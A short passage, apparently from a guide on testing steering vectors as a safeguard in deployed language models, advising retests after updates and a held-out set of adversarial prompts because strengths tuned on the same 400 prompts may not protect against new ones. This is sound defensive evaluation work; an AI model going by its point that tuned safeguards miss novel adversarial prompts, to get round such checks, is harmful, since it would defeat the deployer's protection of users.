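More than one row may apply. The last is often the cheapest solution.

The deployer has to rerun the test after any correction or model update. An updated model may respond differently to the same vectors, and the old baseline no longer applies to it, so the deployer also has to retest the model without steering.

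A deployer who keeps adjusting the strengths until the same 400 prompts pass may end up with settings that suit only those prompts. Goyal and Daumé raise a similar concern, that vectors tuned on adversarial prompts may not protect against new ones. The deployer should therefore reserve a separate set of prompts for the final test, including kinds of adversarial prompt not used in the adjustments.
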